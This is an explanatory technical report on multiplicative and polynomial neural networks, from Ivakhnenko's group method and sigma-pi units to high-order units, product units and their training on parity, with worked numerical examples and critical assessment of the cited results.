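# Polynomial and multiplicative neural networks, from sigma-pi units to gated layers

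## What multiplication adds to an artificial neuron

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a *multiplicative neural network*, some units multiply together two or more signals that all depend on the input, which is called a *multiplicative interaction*. A network that uses only sums and products computes a polynomial in its input, so it is called a *polynomial network*. Such designs date back to at least the 1980s, and many current language models contain a related component, the gated layer, which multiplies one weighted sum by a function of another.

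### The additive neuron

An additive neuron takes input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an *activation function* $\varphi$:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

A neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 4 computes the total 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. It then applies an activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, introduce ReLU to high-school seniors as the rule that keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, this neuron outputs 2. If the bias were 1, the total would be −1 and the output would be 0.

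A *layer* is a group of neurons that read the same inputs, and its *width* is the number of neurons in it. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold the weights, the whole layer computes $\varphi(Wx + b)$, with the activation function $\varphi$ applied to each entry. Grosse's course notes, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, explain that without the activation function, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer with different weights, because $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$.

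Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Backpropagation* finds those directions with the chain rule of calculus. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes it as a forward pass that computes the outputs, then a backward pass that carries the errors from the last layer to the first. This process is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, though *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it often finds good ones.

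### Four points that no weighted sum can sort

Take the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and ask for a function that is positive where $x_1x_2$ is positive and negative where $x_1x_2$ is negative. Suppose an affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, could do it: $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Adding its values at opposite corners cancels the weights:

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2b = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1).$$

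The left-hand sum must be positive and the right-hand sum negative, but the two sums are equal, so no weights work. The same result follows from geometry, because the segment between the two positive points crosses the segment between the two negative points at the origin, and no straight boundary can put crossing segments on opposite sides. The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* gives both proofs for exclusive-or, which is the same task with inputs 0 and 1. It also notes that a single threshold neuron can compute all of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs except exclusive-or and its complement.

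One product removes the obstacle, since $x_1x_2$ already has the right sign everywhere.

Additive networks can also compute exclusive-or if they have a hidden layer between input and output. Grosse uses one hidden neuron that switches on when at least one input is 1, another that switches on when both are, and an output neuron that switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Statisticians call a joint effect of several variables an interaction when it is more than the sum of their separate effects. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) traces interactions in ordinary networks to the hidden units with nonlinear activation functions. An additive network therefore produces interactions indirectly, by applying nonlinear functions to sums.

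How well that works depends on the bend. If the activation function squares its input, two neurons give the product exactly, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Squaring is itself a multiplication. The graph of a ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces, whereas the graph of $x_1x_2$ is curved everywhere, so a finite ReLU network can only approximate the product over a region of real inputs. The interesting differences between additive and multiplicative designs are therefore mostly in how many units they need, how much training they take, and how hard it is to work out afterwards what the network does.

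### Products as tables of coefficients

To compare the designs it helps to have one notation for all of them. Any sum of terms like $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ is a *quadratic form* $x^\top Mx$, where the entry $M_{ij}$ is the coefficient on $x_ix_j$. For the product $x_1x_2$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = (2, 3)$, the vector $Mx$ is (1.5, 1), and $x^\top Mx$ = 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 6, which equals 2 × 3, as expected. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets the same form include terms of lower degree. For example, $4x_1$ becomes $4 \cdot x_1 \cdot 1$, which is 4 times a product of two entries. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues handle biases this way in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

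A layer with several outputs has one matrix for each. Suppose a layer should output $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. The matrix for the second output has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At (2, 3), the outputs are 6 and −5. Stacked, the two matrices form the layer's *coefficient tensor*, a third-order tensor. This is an array with three indices, $T_{kij}$, where $k$ indexes the output and $i$ and $j$ index the pair of inputs.

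Higher *degree*, the largest number of input factors in any term, means more indices. With one output and degree three, the entry $T_{ijk}$ multiplies $x_ix_jx_k$. *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) works through the cubic $3x_1^2x_2$, whose tensor has a 1 in each of the positions 112, 121 and 211. At (2, 3) each of the three entries contributes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, for a total of 36. (The vocabulary is a nuisance at this point. The order of a tensor is its number of indices, while older papers on neural networks say "order" for the degree of a unit.)

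The three equal entries are a choice. A single 3 in position 112 would give the same cubic, just as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the same $x_1x_2$ as $M$ does. These two matrices differ by an antisymmetric matrix $A$, one that changes sign when its rows and columns trade places, and such a matrix contributes nothing. Pearce and colleagues prove it in a line: $x^\top Ax$ is a single number, so transposing leaves it alone, but transposing also turns $A$ into $-A$, so the number equals its own negative and must be zero. For higher degrees the reason is simply that $x_1x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_1$ are equal, so only the total over all orderings of the indices affects the function.

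Averaging each entry over those orderings gives the symmetric version of the tensor. Comon, Golub and colleagues (2008), in *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank*, show that symmetric tensors and homogeneous polynomials (those whose terms all have the same degree) correspond one to one. They work with complex numbers; *Tensor Spectral Threshold is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-Hard* (2026) states the correspondence for real numbers, the case that applies to network weights. Two polynomial networks with quite different weights therefore compute the same function if and only if their symmetric coefficient tensors are equal.

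Symmetry also reduces the number of free coefficients, from $n^k$ to $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ for $n$ inputs and degree $k$, but the number is still large. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so one output of degree two has 307,720 free coefficients. One output of degree three has about 80.6 million, which is impractical to store or train directly.

### From large tensors to elementwise products

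The way out begins with the *outer product* of two vectors, the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other:

$$(1,2) \otimes (3,4) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outer product of the weight vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4) is the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Its quadratic form factorizes into $(x_1+2x_2)(3x_1+4x_2)$. At (2, 3), the factors give 8 × 18 = 144, and the four matrix terms give 12 + 24 + 36 + 72 = 144. An outer product therefore contains the coefficients of the product of two weighted sums. For 784 inputs, the two weight vectors contain 1,568 numbers, while the full matrix has 614,656 entries.

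A *CP decomposition* (canonical polyadic) writes a tensor as a sum of such outer products, with as many vectors in each term as the tensor has indices:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes \cdots \otimes z_r.$$

Comon and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Hitchcock in 1927. The smallest number of terms needed is the *rank* of the tensor, and *Tensor Cookbook* (2026) warns against confusing it with the number of terms in a particular decomposition, which may be larger. *CP-MLPs* (2026) explains that in a network, each term becomes a product of weighted sums of the inputs, and a layer of width $m$ adds $m$ of these products, so the number of terms is the layer's width.

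If a layer's units can multiply two different sums, the number of products it needs is the smallest rank among all tensors with the right symmetric part, which can be lower than the rank of the symmetric tensor itself. For example, the symmetric matrix $M$ of $x_1x_2$ has rank two, and the identity above with two squares is one of its decompositions. The non-symmetric matrix with a single 1 gives the same function but has rank one, so such a unit needs only one product, $x_1$ times $x_2$.

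Degree three brings something stranger. A unit that multiplies three freely chosen sums gets $3x_1^2x_2$ in one go. If each unit must instead cube a single sum, the polynomial needs three units:

$$3x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^3 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^3 - x_2^3.$$

Two cubes never give $3x_1^2x_2$ exactly, but they can come arbitrarily close, since $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^3 - x_1^3\right]$ tends to it as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At (2, 3) with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the expression gives 36.54 instead of 36. Each cube then has a coefficient of magnitude 100, which grows without limit as the error goes to zero. Comon and colleagues conclude that finding the best approximation with a given number of symmetric terms is ill-posed in general, because a best one may not exist. A network with two cubing units and this target could presumably keep lowering its loss while its weights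 grew without limit.

The last ingredient is the *elementwise product*, also called the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry: (1, 2) ⊙ (3, 4) = (3, 8). It is how a computer evaluates all terms of a CP decomposition at once. Put the vectors $u_r$ into the rows of a matrix $U$ and the vectors $v_r$ into the rows of $V$. Then $Ux \odot Vx$ lists the $R$ products, and a further matrix $W$ mixes them into outputs: $W(Ux \odot Vx)$. For the pair of outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, choose

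$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let $W$ pass both products through unchanged. At (2, 3) the layer computes (2, 5) ⊙ (3, −1) = (6, −5), with two hidden units.

In *Hadamard product in deep learning*, Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) survey networks built on this operation. They note that the number of parameters grows exponentially with the degree $N$ if each degree has its own full coefficient tensor, but only with $N^2$ in a simple CP version. That version gives each output only one product per degree, so it cannot represent most polynomials of degree $N$.

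### Expressivity, trainability and tractability

This report applies three measures to every design. The first, *expressivity*, means which functions a network can represent, and with how many units or parameters. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines expressive capacity as the range of functions alone, but the range is not very informative without the count. For example, Grosse's general recipe for an additive network can represent every function of $D$ yes-or-no inputs, but it uses one hidden neuron for each possible combination of input values. For 20 inputs, it needs more than a million neurons and amounts to a lookup table.

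*Trainability* means how reliably and how fast gradient-based training finds good weights. *A Differentiable Transition Between Additive and Multiplicative Neurons* (2016) reports a small experiment on data generated by a polynomial. One network multiplied from the start, using logarithms and exponentials, so its structure exactly matched that of the data. It did worse than a network whose neurons began as mostly additive and could shift towards multiplication during training. The paper's hypothesis is that multiplication combined with random starting weights produces a loss surface full of deep local minima. A single synthetic task can't establish that in general, but it does show that matching the structure of the data doesn't guarantee learning it.

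*Tractability* is the extent to which a network's behaviour can be derived mathematically from its weights. The two-unit layer above is easy to analyse because multiplying out $U$, $V$ and $W$ gives its coefficient tensor, which determines the output for every input. Pearce and colleagues argue that elementwise activation functions make such derivations hard in ordinary networks.

The designs differ mainly in where the products occur. Sigma-pi units add weighted products of chosen inputs. Product units multiply inputs raised to learned powers, and pi-sigma networks multiply several learned sums. Tensor networks break a large coefficient tensor into small connected ones. Deep polynomial networks stack elementwise products, so the polynomial's degree rises from layer to layer. Gated layers usually pass one of two factors through a nonlinear function before multiplying them.

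## Sigma-pi and higher-order units

Even a modest number of inputs can form far more products than a network can hold, so the designer of a multiplicative network needs a way to select some of them. In the late 1960s Alexey Ivakhnenko, a cyberneticist in Kyiv, used an automatic search to do this.

### The group method of data handling

Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, describes the *group method of data handling*, which builds a network one layer at a time from very small polynomials. Each unit takes two inputs and computes

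$$y = a_0 + a_1x_i + a_2x_j + a_3x_ix_j + a_4x_i^2 + a_5x_j^2.$$

For every pair of inputs, the procedure finds the six coefficients that give the smallest squared error on the training data, which only requires solving six linear equations. It then measures each unit's error on separate data, keeps the best units, and uses their outputs as the inputs of the next layer. Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, in which the grower sows many seeds, keeps the best plants and crosses them. The procedure adds layers until the error on the separate data stops falling.

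Each layer can double the degree, since a quadratic of quadratics has degree four. In Ivakhnenko's main example, a model of the British economy, 14 inputs gave 91 pairs, and the procedure kept the best 14 in every layer. The error reached its first minimum in the sixth layer, where the degree is $2^6$ = 64. A general polynomial of degree 64 in 14 variables has about $10^{15}$ coefficients, but one output in the sixth layer depends on at most 43 units, with 258 coefficients in total.

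The evidence that this worked is weak. Ivakhnenko had ten data points for fitting and three for selection, and put the points with the least variation in the selection group. The reported error of 2.71 percent comes from those three points, which the procedure had already used to choose among 546 candidate units. The forecast for 1969 is a fairer test. The true value of the economic index was 0.691. A simple cubic trend predicted 0.6857, which was slightly closer than the 0.6978 predicted after the network's correction.

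The search also can't find some targets that the network can represent. Suppose three inputs each take the values 1 and −1, and the target is $x_1x_2x_3$. Two layers can represent it by computing $x_1x_2$ and then multiplying by $x_3$. But over the eight possible input combinations, no function of only two inputs correlates with the target, so the best quadratic for every pair is the constant zero. The selection step therefore has no basis for choosing one pair over another.

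### How high the degree must be

In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1967), at MIT, studied which degree a task requires. They consider images whose pixels are 0 or 1, and units that compare a weighted sum of pixel products with a threshold. The *order* of a yes-or-no property is the smallest degree with which such a unit can compute it. Exclusive-or has order two, in line with the four-point argument of the previous section. The property of having exactly $M$ active pixels also has order two, because if $s$ is the number of active pixels, $-(s-M)^2 \ge 0$ holds only when $s = M$, and $s^2$ expands into products of two pixels. Convexity has order at most three. No fixed degree is enough to compute connectedness, meaning that a figure is all in one piece, for images of every size.

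Parity, the question of whether the number of active pixels is odd, is the extreme case. Minsky and Papert prove that it requires a product of all the pixels. They also prove that every yes-or-no function of $N$ pixels is a weighted sum of products, so one unit could in principle compute anything, but there are $2^N$ products to weight. For parity on nine pixels the exact sum has 511 terms and coefficients as large as 256. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, remark that the coefficients for parity may take up more memory than a plain list of the patterns to accept. (Much of this depends on the encoding. If the pixels are 1 and −1, parity is a single product of all nine, though its degree is still nine.)

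According to Giles and Maxwell's *Learning, invariance, and generalization in high-order neural networks*, Minsky and Papert concluded that units of high degree were impractical because of the "combinatorial explosion" of terms, and that units of degree one were too limited to be interesting. The researchers who returned to multiplication in the 1980s mostly accepted that high-degree units were impractical and looked for small sets of products that would be sufficient.

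### Sigma-pi units

A *sigma-pi unit* takes a weighted sum of products of chosen inputs. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators introduced the name in 1986, though Mel and Koch, in *Sigma-Pi Learning*, credit Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard with proposing units of this general type in 1982. The total input to the unit is

$$\text{net} = \sum_{c} w_c \prod_{i \in c} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, each $c$ is a group of units whose outputs the designer has chosen to multiply, and $w_c$ is the weight on that group's product. If every group has only one member, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

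Take a unit A that receives the product of B and C and the product of D and E:

$$\text{net}_A = w_1a_Ba_C + w_2a_Da_E.$$

When B outputs 0, C has no effect on A. When B outputs 1, C's signal reaches A with the full weight $w_1$. B therefore acts as a gate for C, the same basic arrangement used in the gated layers of current language models. With both weights fixed at 1, C contributes $a_B \times a_C$, so B's output acts as the weight of an ordinary connection from C to A. If B outputs 0.5 and C outputs 0.8, A receives 0.4. If B's output then rises to 1, A receives 0.8, although no stored weight has changed. One part of the network can thus change the effective weights in another part from one input to the next, whereas in an additive network only training changes the weights.

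The inventors set no limit on how many signals a group could contain, but none of their applications needed a product of more than two.

### Learning exclusive-or in one pass

In 1987 C. Lee Giles and Tom Maxwell published experiments with what they called high-order units. Such a unit computes

$$y = S\Big(w_0 + \sum_j w_jx_j + \sum_{j,k} w_{jk}x_jx_k + \dots\Big),$$

up to a chosen degree, where $S$ is a threshold or a smooth version of one. Giles and Maxwell regard most of their networks as special cases of sigma-pi networks, and the difference is mainly in the use. They put the products in a single layer, where there are no hidden units to train, so the products are fixed functions of the input and the unit is an ordinary additive neuron that receives extra inputs. Simple learning rules from the 1950s and 1960s then apply. A related network for storing patterns had already done well: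 Lee, Doolen and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Using a Higher Order Correlation Network*, report a drastic increase in memory capacity and speed over the standard method, which correlates signals only in pairs.

For exclusive-or, Giles and Maxwell use inputs of 1 and −1 and ask for 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. (Strictly this is the complement of exclusive-or, which makes no difference to the argument.) The unit outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2$. After each example with target $t$ and output $y$, the perceptron rule adds $(t-y)$ times the relevant input or product to each weight:

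$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (t-y)x_i, \qquad w_{12} \leftarrow w_{12} + (t-y)x_1x_2.$$

When an answer is correct, $t-y$ is zero and the weights don't change. All three weights start at zero, and a total of zero counts as −1. One pass through the four examples goes as follows.

| Input | Target | Output | Weights $(w_1, w_2, w_{12})$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | (2, 2, 2) |
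| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | (0, 0, 4) |

The final unit outputs the sign of $4x_1x_2$, which is right for all four inputs.

This happens because the target is itself $x_1x_2$. When the unit is wrong, $t-y$ equals $2t$, so every mistake raises $w_{12}$ by $2t \cdot x_1x_2 = 2t^2 = 2$. The other two weights get +2 from the example (1, 1) and −2 from (−1, −1), which cancel. Giles and Maxwell explain this in terms of correlation. The product is perfectly correlated with the target, while each input has zero correlation with it.

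Some starting weights require more than one pass. If $w_{12}$ starts at −10, for example, four mistakes in the first pass raise it only to −2. Giles and Maxwell also write that the unit can learn any yes-or-no function of the two inputs in one pass, which is too strong. The unit has no constant term, so its totals over the four inputs add up to zero and can't all be positive, as a function that is always yes would require.

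Giles and Maxwell contrast their result with the thousands of passes that a trainable hidden unit needed at the time. The comparison somewhat favors the high-order unit, because its designer had already supplied the one product that solves the problem. They themselves call the product term "equivalent to a handcrafted hidden unit."

### Invariance from shared weights

Exclusive-or is symmetric in that its answer stays the same when both inputs change sign. If the unit adds its totals for both versions of an input, $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ cancel, the product term doubles, and training only has to find the sign of one weight. Giles and Maxwell apply the same idea to images, where the most useful symmetry is *translation* (a T moved to the left is still a T).

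Take a row of pixels that wraps around at the ends, and look at the degree-two part of a unit. Shifting the image by $m$ pixels replaces $x_j$ with $x_{j+m}$, and renaming the indices moves the shift into the weights:

$$\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,x_{j+m}x_{k+m} = \sum_{j,k} w_{j-m,\,k-m}\,x_jx_k.$$

With the weights in symmetric form, this equals the original sum for every image only if $w_{jk} = w_{j-m,\,k-m}$ for every shift $m$. Choosing $m = j$ gives $w_{jk} = w_{0,\,k-j}$. The weight depends on the relative position $d = k-j$ and on nothing else, so the sum becomes

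$$\sum_d w_d \sum_j x_jx_{j+d}.$$

When each pixel is 0 or 1, the inner sum counts the pairs of active pixels at distance $d$. The row 110000 has one pair at distance 1, and the row 101000 has one pair at distance 2. Shifting either row leaves its counts unchanged, so a unit with different values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ separates the two patterns wherever they are. Real images don't wrap around, but Giles and Maxwell assume that edge effects are negligible.

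The same argument at degree one forces all the weights to be equal, so the unit can only count active pixels. Minsky and Papert had proved this for any set of transformations that can carry every pixel to every other. They had also proved that if a unit of degree $k$ can compute an invariant property, so can a unit of degree $k$ with equal weights on equivalent products. The proof takes the average of the unit's totals over an image and all its transformed versions. These totals must be on the same side of the threshold, so their average is too, and in that average every product has the same weight as its equivalents. Sharing weights therefore does not reduce expressivity, provided that the target has the symmetry.

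However, a translation-invariant unit of degree two must give the same output for 1101 and its mirror image 1011, because each has one pair of active pixels at distance 1, one at distance 2 and one at distance 3. In two dimensions, such a unit cannot distinguish any shape from its copy turned by 180 degrees, such as p and d in a plain typeface. Products of three pixels can separate such pairs.

Giles, Griffin and Maxwell (1988), in *Encoding Geometric Invariances in Higher-Order Neural Networks*, extend the method to changes of size and to rotation. For example, a degree-two weight that depends only on the slope of the line between two pixels is invariant to both translation and scale. They trained a small scale-invariant network with an 8 × 8 input to distinguish a T from a C at one size, and it still told them apart when the size changed by up to a factor of four. They warn that, unless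 carefully designed, these networks do worse than simpler conventional ones on noisy input.

### Clumps and letters

Giles and Maxwell tested generalization on the task of telling whether a string of nine pixels contains two or three clumps of adjacent active pixels. Their degree-two unit took as inputs the products of pixels at most four apart. Without shared weights, the unit was nearly perfect on new strings after training on as little as an eighth of all inputs. With shared weights, it needed fewer examples, and its accuracy fell to 85 percent when the training set was a twentieth of all inputs. A degree-one unit classifies barely more than half of the strings correctly.

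The trained weights were also readable. After Giles and Maxwell discarded the small ones, the large ones formed a formula that counts edges. It is easy to see why such a formula works, because the number of clumps equals the number of active pixels minus the number of adjacent active pairs:

$$\sum_j x_j - \sum_j x_jx_{j+1}.$$

The number of clumps in a string is the number of active pixels minus the number of adjacent active pairs. The string 011001100 has four active pixels and two such pairs, which gives two clumps, and 110011011 has six active pixels and three pairs, which gives three. This is an early example of the tractability that polynomial units offer, though Giles and Maxwell concede that they designed the network for this problem.

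Giles and Maxwell's harder task was to distinguish a T from a C in any position on a 10 × 10 grid and in any of four orientations. Each letter fits in a 3 × 3 square, and telling them apart requires looking at three pixels at once. They used one unit of degree three, restricted to products of pixels within a 3 × 3 window, with weights that depend only on the pixels' relative positions. These restrictions leave fewer than 81 weights. Because the weights ignore absolute position, the unit responds the same way wherever the letter appears, so it only had to learn the rotated versions. From random starting weights it found a correct solution in one to ten passes, while networks that trained hidden units needed thousands.

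### The number of weights

Without a window or shared weights, the count grows quickly. With the constant 1 appended to the $N$ inputs as before, every term of degree $K$ or lower is a choice of exactly $K$ factors from $N+1$ candidates, with repetition allowed and order ignored, and the number of such choices is

$$\binom{N+K}{K}.$$

With two inputs and degree two, this gives the six coefficients of Ivakhnenko's units. With 100 inputs, a single output needs 176,851 weights at degree three and about 4.6 million at degree four. If every input is 1 or −1, the squares are constant and the unit can drop every product with a repeated factor, but at degree three that still leaves 166,751 weights.

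Giles and Maxwell suggest several ways to cut the list of products. A designer who knows the order of the problem can stop at that degree, and can use known symmetries to merge many weights into one. Otherwise, the designer can measure each product's correlation with the target on sample data and keep only the strongest, or use a genetic algorithm to search for useful products. Correlation is more reliable here than in Ivakhnenko's search because it tests the product of three inputs directly, without requiring a pair of them to look promising first. However, the designer must calculate every candidate product at least once.

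Giles and colleagues note that sharing weights to make a degree-two unit translation invariant reduces its number of weights from order $N^2$ to order $N$, but the number of multiplications stays at order $N^2$.

### Object recognition with fewer connections

In *Higher-Order Neural Networks Applied to 2D and 3D Object Recognition*, Spirkovska and Reid (1994), at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted a unit that would recognize an object in any position, at any size and at any rotation within the image plane. Three pixels form a triangle whose angles stay the same under all three changes, so they gave the same weight to all triplets of pixels that form similar triangles. In principle, the unit then needs only one training view of each object.

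The trouble was the number of triplets. A 9 × 9 image has 85,320 of them and a 128 × 128 image has about 730 billion. Their computer could store 5.6 million connections, which limited the images to 18 × 18 pixels. Spirkovska and Reid tried leaving out most of the triplets in several ways, using the T and C task as a test:

- Keeping only triplets of nearby pixels raised the limit to 24 × 24. The unit made errors unless the allowed distance was at least a third of the image's width.
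- Keeping an arbitrary fraction of the triplets failed. When an object moves or rotates, it can land on triplets that the sample happens to omit, which destroys the invariance.
- Keeping triplets whose distances fall within certain preselected ranges worked up to 64 × 64 pixels, with 5.5 million connections instead of about 10 billion. Accuracy was 100 percent for shifts and quarter turns, but the unit lost its invariance to size, and training took days.

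Changing the input worked best. *Coarse coding* represents one fine image as several overlapping grids of large pixels, each slightly offset from the others. Ten grids of 10 × 10 pixels can represent a 100 × 100 image. The unit applies the same 161,700 triplets to each grid and adds up the results, whereas the fine image has about 160 billion triplets. Spirkovska and Reid used this method to train a unit in fewer than ten passes to distinguish T from C in images of about 4,096 × 4,096 pixels.

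They also trained units to distinguish between pairs of aircraft in 127 × 127 pixel images, using one view of each aircraft. The units classified all the shifted and rotated test images correctly, and all the scaled ones down to 70 percent of the original size. On noisy images, accuracy was perfect until the standard deviation of the noise passed about 23 grey levels out of 256, but no better than guessing by 40. These are impressive results for one training view, but each network had only two aircraft to choose between, and Spirkovska and Reid did not try a degree-three unit on more than four objects.

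### Sigma-pi units as a model of dendrites

Mel and Koch proposed in 1989 that some neurons in the cerebral cortex work like sigma-pi units. A neuron receives signals at synapses on its dendrites, the branches that carry input towards the cell body. In their model, neighbouring synapses form clusters, and a cluster responds strongly only if all its inputs are active at the same time. Multiplying the inputs would produce this response, but so would a local threshold, which Mel and Koch think is the more likely biological mechanism.

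Suppose that each input fibre responds most strongly to one value of one quantity, such as the angle of a joint, and that its response falls off along a bell curve on either side. The product of two such responses is

$$e^{-(p-p_0)^2/2}\,e^{-(q-q_0)^2/2} = e^{-[(p-p_0)^2+(q-q_0)^2]/2},$$

a bump centred on one particular combination of values, $(p_0, q_0)$. A weighted sum of many such bumps can approximate a complicated function, much as a table with smooth interpolation between its entries would. The unit learns by adjusting only the weight $w_j$ on each cluster:

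$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,c_j\,t - \beta\,w_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the cluster's response, $t$ is a teaching signal that arrives by another route, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small constants. The weights settle where the two terms balance on average, at $\alpha/\beta$ times the average of $c_jt$. This is a form of Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between signals that are active together. It uses only information available at the synapse and does not need the neuron's error, unlike the rule that Giles and Maxwell used for exclusive-or.

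The number of products is a difficulty for brains too. Three quantities with 100 fibres each give a million possible clusters of three. Mel and Koch treat a clump of about 100 neurons as one large sigma-pi unit, since such units can add their outputs. At 5,000 available synapses per neuron, the clump has room for at most about 166,000 clusters. They suggest that the brain forms clusters only when it needs them, and that the dense tangle of fibres in the outer layer of the cortex brings almost any small set of fibres close together somewhere. The proposal fits several anatomical facts, but Mel and Koch present no experiment that tests it, and they leave open whether clusters on the same dendritic tree can respond independently enough for the model to work.

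## Product units and pi-sigma networks

Most of the methods described so far shorten the list of products that a high-degree unit has to weight. Product units and pi-sigma networks, two designs from around 1990, do not use such a list.

### Learning the exponents

Durbin and Rumelhart (1989), in *Product Units*, proposed the product unit, which raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results:

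$$y = \prod_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{w_i}.$$

A product unit with exponents (2, 1) turns the input (2, 3) into 2² × 3 = 12. A summing unit with weight 3 on that output gives 36, the value of the cubic $3x_1^2x_2$ from the first section. An exponent of zero removes an input, so one unit with $N$ weights can compute any single term of any degree. Exponents can also be fractional or negative. For example, (1, −1) gives the ratio $x_1/x_2$, and 0.5 gives a square root. A polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ product units and a summing unit on top.

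For positive inputs the same formula is

$$y = \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \log x_i\Big),$$

an ordinary weighted sum with logarithms before it and an exponential after it. Negative inputs cause trouble, because a fractional power of a negative number is generally complex. According to Malinovská, Holenda and Malinovský (2024), in *QuasiNet*, Durbin and Rumelhart dealt with this by keeping only the real part of the result.

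For inputs of 1 and −1 this leads to a simple formula. Since $\log 1 = 0$ and $\log(-1) = i\pi$, only the inputs equal to −1 contribute. If $s$ is the sum of their weights, then

$$y = e^{i\pi s} = \cos(\pi s) + i\sin(\pi s),$$

and the real part is $\cos(\pi s)$. When every weight is 1, $s$ is the number of inputs equal to −1, so the output is 1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. One product unit with $N$ weights therefore computes parity, which requires degree $N$.

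### Why small starting weights fail

Training may not find the right weights even when they exist. In *Product Unit Learning* (1995), Leerink, Giles and colleagues tried to train a network with six inputs, one product unit and a summing output unit on parity, and found that standard backpropagation "simply does not work".

Part of the reason is the choice of starting weights. Programmers usually start a network with small random weights, because an S-shaped activation function is steepest near a total of zero and almost flat for large totals. The cosine is the other way round. If $x_j = -1$, the derivative of the output with respect to $w_j$ is

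$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_j} = -\pi\sin(\pi s),$$

and if $x_j = 1$ it is zero. When all weights are small, $s$ is close to zero for every input, so the unit sits on the flat top of the cosine and outputs about 1 whatever it receives. At $s$ = 0.01 the slope has a magnitude of about 0.1, compared with a maximum of 3.14 at $s$ = 0.5. Leerink and colleagues instead drew the starting weights from the range −2 to 2, and found that their size hardly mattered as long as they were large enough.

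This was sufficient for very small problems. With more than three inputs, training still usually ended in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although better settings exist elsewhere. Leerink and colleagues therefore compared backpropagation with two methods that search the whole range of weights. Random search draws a new value for each weight in turn and keeps it if the error falls. Simulated annealing does the same but sometimes accepts a worse value, with a probability that shrinks over time. Each method had ten runs of at most 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on parity:

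| Inputs | Backpropagation | Simulated annealing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 of 10 runs, 34 epochs | 10 of 10, 12.6 epochs | 10 of 10, 15.2 epochs |
| 8 | 2 of 10 runs, 700 epochs | 10 of 10, 52.8 epochs | 10 of 10, 45.4 epochs |
| 10 | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10, 99.9 epochs | 10 of 10, 74.1 epochs |

The epoch counts are averages over the successful runs. Random search takes more computation than its epoch count suggests, because it must recompute the error for every weight it changes.

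Leerink and colleagues attribute random search's success to the small number of weights, at most 11, and to the large share of weight settings that solve parity. But with ten inputs, fewer than one setting in ten million solves it, because each weight has to be close to 1 or −1, with deviations that nearly cancel or add up to very little. It probably matters more that random search changes one weight at a time and keeps every improvement. Leerink and colleagues concede that such global methods are impractical for larger networks.

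### Restarts, hints and growing networks

Parity suits a product unit unusually well, so Leerink and colleagues also trained a single unit on each of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs. The product unit could compute 208 of them, while a summing unit could compute only 104. The product unit also learned all 16 functions of two inputs.

The advantage comes from the cosine form. A summing unit divides the input space with one flat boundary. A cosine unit with a bias added to $s$ divides it into parallel stripes of equal width, with alternating answers. When the stripes are wide enough, all the inputs lie in the two stripes on either side of one boundary, so the unit can do everything a summing unit can.

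No training method in the comparison learned all 208 functions by itself. On average, backpropagation learned 189.2 of them, simulated annealing 196.1 and random search 167.4. Backpropagation learned all 208, in an average of 44.3 epochs, when it restarted with new random weights after any run of 120 epochs without success.

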